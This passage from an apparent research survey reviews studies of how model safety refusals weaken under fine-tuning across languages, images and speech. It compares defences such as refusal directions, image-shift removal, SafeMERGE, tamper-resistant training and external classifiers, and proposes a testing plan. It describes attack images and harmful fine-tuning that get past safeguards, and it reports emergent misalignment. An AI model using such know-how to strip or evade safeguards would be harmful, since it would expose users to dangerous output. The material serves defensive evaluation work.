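If a model uses the same mechanism to refuse harmful text, images and speech, developers can strengthen it using text and expect some of the benefit to carry over to images and speech. But a user who weakens it through text may also weaken it for every other input. Separate mechanisms would contain the damage, though developers would then need harmful examples for each modality and language to train them.

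Training one model on more varied data is not enough to stop the removal of one safeguard from carrying over to others. All inputs pass through the same backbone, and fine-tuning changes many of its weights at once, so even separate safety mechanisms could fail together. Fine-tuning leaves intact only safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier that checks requests and answers.

The evidence so far suggests that models use the same refusal mechanism for different kinds of input, but that some inputs activate it only weakly. If so, training on text data should restore that mechanism fairly well, but do less to help a model detect harm in a photograph or in a language it handles poorly.

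### Protecting many languages with data from a few

*AnchorRep* (2026) tests a defence built from an English refusal direction on 100 harmful requests in English, Spanish and Chinese, with every answer labelled by hand. In Mistral-7B, harmful answers fell from 12 to 2 in Spanish, from 5 to 0 in English and from 5 to 2 in Chinese. The Chinese change could easily be chance, but the Spanish one is less likely to be. Llama-3-8B hardly changed, but it had given at most five harmful answers in any language without the defence.

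Nikkumbh and colleagues tested two ways to limit the damage that fine-tuning on harmless data did to Tiny Aya Global. Both used 47 of the original model's refusals, in English, Korean and Chinese. The first, SafeGrad, adjusts training steps that conflict with those refusals. The second mixes five copies of each refusal into the training data. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training | Korean answers flagged as harmful | Harmless English requests refused |
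|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.9% | 6.4% |
| With SafeGrad | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| With refusals mixed in | 7.1% | 14.4% |

Mixing in refusals gave the lowest rate of flagged answers but increased over-refusal. SafeGrad also helped in Swahili, which was in neither the training data nor the 47 refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate for harmful Swahili requests, but with SafeGrad it rose from 50.9% to 55.5%, with no rise for harmless ones. A shared refusal step would produce this result, although the classifier was unreliable in Swahili and the 47 refusals came from the same benchmark as the test requests.

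Safeguards are much weaker in some languages than in others. *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1 of 100 requests in English, 36 in Greek and 38 in Irish. A prompt-based defence reduced these counts to 0, 1 and 1. The model could therefore refuse in Greek and Irish, but often did not do so without the defence. These counts do not include refusals of harmless requests, which the defence may also have increased.

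### Correcting for the effect of an image

Some defences change a vision-language model's internal state while it runs. MARS, for example, amplifies a refusal direction taken from text. Other methods subtract a direction linked to the image, but their developers usually tested them on only one model. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches on five models at three layers each, or 15 settings in total.

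They began with harmful requests that each model refused as plain text, then added images designed to get around the safeguards. One defence removes the average shift that harmless images cause in the model's state:

$$\tilde{h}(x) = h(x) - \lVert \Delta h(x) \rVert \, m$$

Here h(x) is the state on request x with its image, Δh(x) is the shift that a harmless image causes on the same request, and m is the average direction of these shifts, scaled to length 1. If a harmless image moves the state by 4 units, the defence subtracts 4 units along m. The researchers changed the state by the same amount in every direction they tested, so differences in the results came from the direction alone.

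At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the images cut refusals from 100% to 15.9%. Removing the average shift raised refusals to 61.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 15.9%. Removing the average shift clearly outperformed removing a random direction in 13 of the 15 settings, or 11 after correcting for the 15 comparisons.

Yin and colleagues then compared this defence with three others. The first subtracts a direction calculated from text requests the model refused and text requests it answered. The second subtracts the difference between the shifts caused by attack images and by harmless images. The third tells the model to ignore the image. The last three columns count the settings in which no other method did better on both refusals and accuracy.

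| Defence | Rise in refusals, points | Loss of accuracy on image questions, points | LLaVA-1.5 (of 6) | Qwen (of 6) | Pixtral (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove average image shift | 21.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Remove text-based direction | 17.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove attack-specific shift | 25.9 | 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Instruction to ignore the image | 26.7 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Remove random direction | −1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

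No method was best for every model. The instruction worked best in Qwen2.5-VL, whose accuracy on image questions did not fall, so the model evidently still used the images. The counts are a weak measure of protection, since even the random direction was among the best methods in two Pixtral settings. The text-based direction restored some refusals of requests with images, which supports a partly shared mechanism, but it was less effective than the other three defences.

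The measured benefit depends heavily on how researchers count refusals. Removing the average shift raised refusals by an average of 41 points in the first test, which looked for stock phrases at the start of the answer. The rise was only 8 points when a language model judged the answers, because the model already counted 81% to 95% of the undefended answers as refusals. The defence still outperformed a random direction in 13 settings, but its practical value may be small.

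The text-based direction and the average image shift had a positive cosine similarity in all 15 settings, ranging from 0.17 to 0.65 with a mean of 0.35. Yin and colleagues conclude that text and image research have found partly the same structure. However, their baseline was random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, where chance similarity is close to zero. Reblitz-Richardson found that models' states vary along far fewer dimensions, so a cosine of 0.35 may be no more than chance. The 15 settings also come from only five models, so the results are not all independent.

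The image directions from LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were nearly perpendicular, and neither worked in the other model. Developers therefore have to calibrate such a defence for each model. Calibration took no more than 97 prompts with harmless images per setting. The two models may still refuse in the same way, because separately trained models have no reason to represent the same thing along the same direction.

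The audit did not include fine-tuned models. Removing an image's effect can at best restore the model's text-only behaviour, so it should help less once fine-tuning has weakened refusal of harmful text requests. Strengthening attention to hazards in an image has a similar limit, because the model must still act on the hazards it detects.

### Remedies after fine-tuning on speech or images

Roh and colleagues tried two remedies for the loss of refusal in audio models. The first was to fine-tune on the harmless recordings least similar to harmful requests. The table gives violation rates on 520 spoken requests when the researchers selected recordings by wording.

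| Model | Before training | Least similar quarter | Least similar half | Least similar three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 3.27% | 3.27% | 2.31% |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 3.27% | 0.19% | 0.77% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 9.62% | 1.73% |

Audio Flamingo 3 also improved in every condition on SafetyBench, a second test with 939 requests. Kimi-Audio's results there were mixed, while Qwen2.5-Omni's violation rate rose from 3.41% to between 17% and 20%. Roh and colleagues suggest that any fine-tuning can disturb a model that starts with so few violations.

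The one reported improvement for Qwen2.5-Omni, to 1.73% on SafetyBench after selecting recordings by sound, is probably a copying error. No whole number of answers out of 939 gives 1.73%, and the same figure appears for the 520-request test.

The second remedy was a written system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. Roh and colleagues tested it on one badly affected version of each model.

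| Model | 520 requests, without → with prompt | SafetyBench, without → with prompt | SafetyBench, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.42% → 0.00% | 21.41% → 5.86% | 11.71% |
| Kimi-Audio | 65.58% → 0.00% | 17.78% → 0.43% | 14.16% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.09% → 0.58% | 24.92% → 5.92% | 3.41% |

Violations fell to nearly zero on the first test, but about 6% remained on SafetyBench for two models. The fine-tuned models could evidently still refuse spoken requests, and a text instruction was enough to make them do so. The comparison included no harmless requests, so the instruction may also have increased over-refusal. It also left out the version of Kimi-Audio with the most violations.

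Gulati and Raval tried to reverse the emergent misalignment they had caused in Gemma 3 4B. They retrained the model on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject. In a separate attempt, they steered it away from the average difference between its internal states and the original model's.

Retraining lowered the misalignment score on image questions from 70.71 to 40.79, and the best steering setting lowered it to 50.36. The original model scored 1.37, so retraining removed about 43% of the increase and steering about 29%. At the highest strength, steering worked best at layer 20 but had almost no effect at layer 25, where the score was 69.09.

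With the same rough correction for worst-of-three scoring as before, the rate of bad answers per attempt would fall from about 34% to 16% after retraining and to 21% with steering. Neither remedy fully removed the harm. The results do not show whether retraining on images helped with text questions.

### Training that resists tampering

Before releasing a model, developers can also try to make its safeguards harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested such defences against nine kinds of tampering, including multilingual fine-tuning. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers, and excluded any attack that reduced a model's general ability by more than 10%.

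All 21 models in the main comparison, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Multilingual harmful fine-tuning gave an average score of 0.76, slightly below the 0.81 to 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning.

The researchers then applied seven defences to three models. The most promising, TAR, lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences cut the Llama models' scores on a test of general knowledge from 38–46% to 7–9% and still did not prevent harmful answers.

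Some defences worked against a much weaker attack. With tuned settings, one, called Booster, reduced the score in Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore help against accidental damage or small amounts of harmful data, even though it fails against a determined attacker.

These tests covered only text models, so they do not show whether resistance learned from text would carry over to image or speech inputs, but a defence that fails on text is unlikely to reliably protect other inputs. Freezing the weights that carry the safeguard has not solved the problem either, because fine-tuning can produce the same harm by changing other weights.

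### Hosted services and downloaded weights

The defences that remain after fine-tuning depend on who controls the model. On a hosted service, customers upload data and the provider trains and runs the model. Huang and colleagues describe a provider that can filter the data, choose the training method and control deployment. People who download a model's weights can do all of this themselves.

| Defence | On a hosted service | With downloaded weights |
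|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The provider can screen uploads | Users choose their own data |
| Refusals added during training | The provider can require them | Users can leave them out |
| Repair after training | The provider can apply it before deployment | Users can skip it |
| System prompt or steering | The provider can apply it to every request | Users can remove it |
| Input and output classifiers | Fine-tuning the main model does not change them | Users can run the model without them |
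| Tamper-resistant training | It stays in the weights, but strong attacks can defeat it | The same |

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, developed a repair that a provider could apply after fine-tuning. It checks each layer's changes against the direction in which safety training had originally moved the weights. Where they differ too much, it blends the changes with those from a model fine-tuned on safe answers:

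$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

With α at 0.7, for example, the layer keeps 70% of the fine-tuned change and takes 30% of the safe one. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics raised its violation rate on one test from 11.3% to 28.3%. The repair reduced the rate to 8.8% and kept the gain in mathematics. These results are for text, so a provider would still have to check whether the repair also restored refusal of harmful requests made through images and speech.

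External classifiers are the clearest way to keep one change from weakening every safeguard, because they are separate from the main model. If the main model answers in text, an output classifier needs to handle only text, whether the request was an image, a recording or a sentence. But it may miss harm that depends on an image, such as a "yes" to someone who sends a photo of a poisonous mushroom and asks if it is safe to eat.

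Classifiers also vary in quality between languages. Nikkumbh and colleagues compared four classifiers with human labels. Only one agreed with the labels on at least 80% of answers in Korean, and it fell below 80% in Swahili. A provider therefore has to test its classifier in every language it serves. None of these studies measures how many harmful answers from a fine-tuned hosted model external classifiers would stop.

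### Which combinations to test first

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that defenders cannot assume they know which modality is compromised. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on English text and plans to offer it with text, images and speech in nine languages. With ten kinds of harm, there are 3 × 9 × 10 = 270 combinations of modality, language and harm. Testing all ten harms in English text covers only ten of these combinations, or 3.7%.

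Testing a model only with English text could miss large changes. Training Tiny Aya Global on English text alone increased its flagged answers far more in Korean than in English, and the same kind of training weakened Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal of spoken requests. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that testing only in English gives inadequate assurance for deployment.

Good results on the intended task are no substitute for safety tests. When Nikkumbh and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Global to summarise news, its summaries improved, but the share of its Korean answers that were flagged rose by 4.5 points.

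Testing all 270 combinations with 100 harmful requests each, before and after fine-tuning, would produce 54,000 answers. The developer could start with about a third of the combinations:

| Order | Inputs | Languages | Kinds of harm | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text | English | All 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Images and speech | English | All 10 | 20 |
| 3 | Text | The other 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 4 | Images and speech | The 3 weakest | 3 | 18 |
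| 5 | Random choice from the rest | Any | Any | 20 |

The first step measures the effect on the form of input used for training, which the developer needs to calculate any transfer ratio. The second changes only the modality, and the third mainly the language. The three kinds of harm could be the most dangerous, the closest to the training data, and the one the model refused least reliably beforehand. The fourth step tests for weaknesses that appear only in combination. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, produced few violations with text in any language but many with image input in Valencian.

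The random choice guards against wrong assumptions in the other four steps. If 20 of the remaining 198 combinations had become unsafe, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 89% of the time.

These 92 combinations would produce 18,400 answers to harmful requests. With 100 requests per combination, a rise from 5% to 18% would be easy to detect, but a rise from 5% to 10% would often be too small to distinguish from chance. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, 92 tests would give four or five false alarms if nothing had changed. The developer should therefore repeat any test that shows a rise, using new requests, and then test neighbouring combinations.

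Tests of each combination should also include harmless requests, which can reveal over-refusal and changes in how the classifier labels the fine-tuned model's answers. Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend that a native speaker also read a sample of the answers without knowing which version of the model wrote each one.

The results should include the worst combinations as well as the average. If 250 combinations had a violation rate of 2% and the other 20 had a rate of 30%, the average would be only 4.1%.
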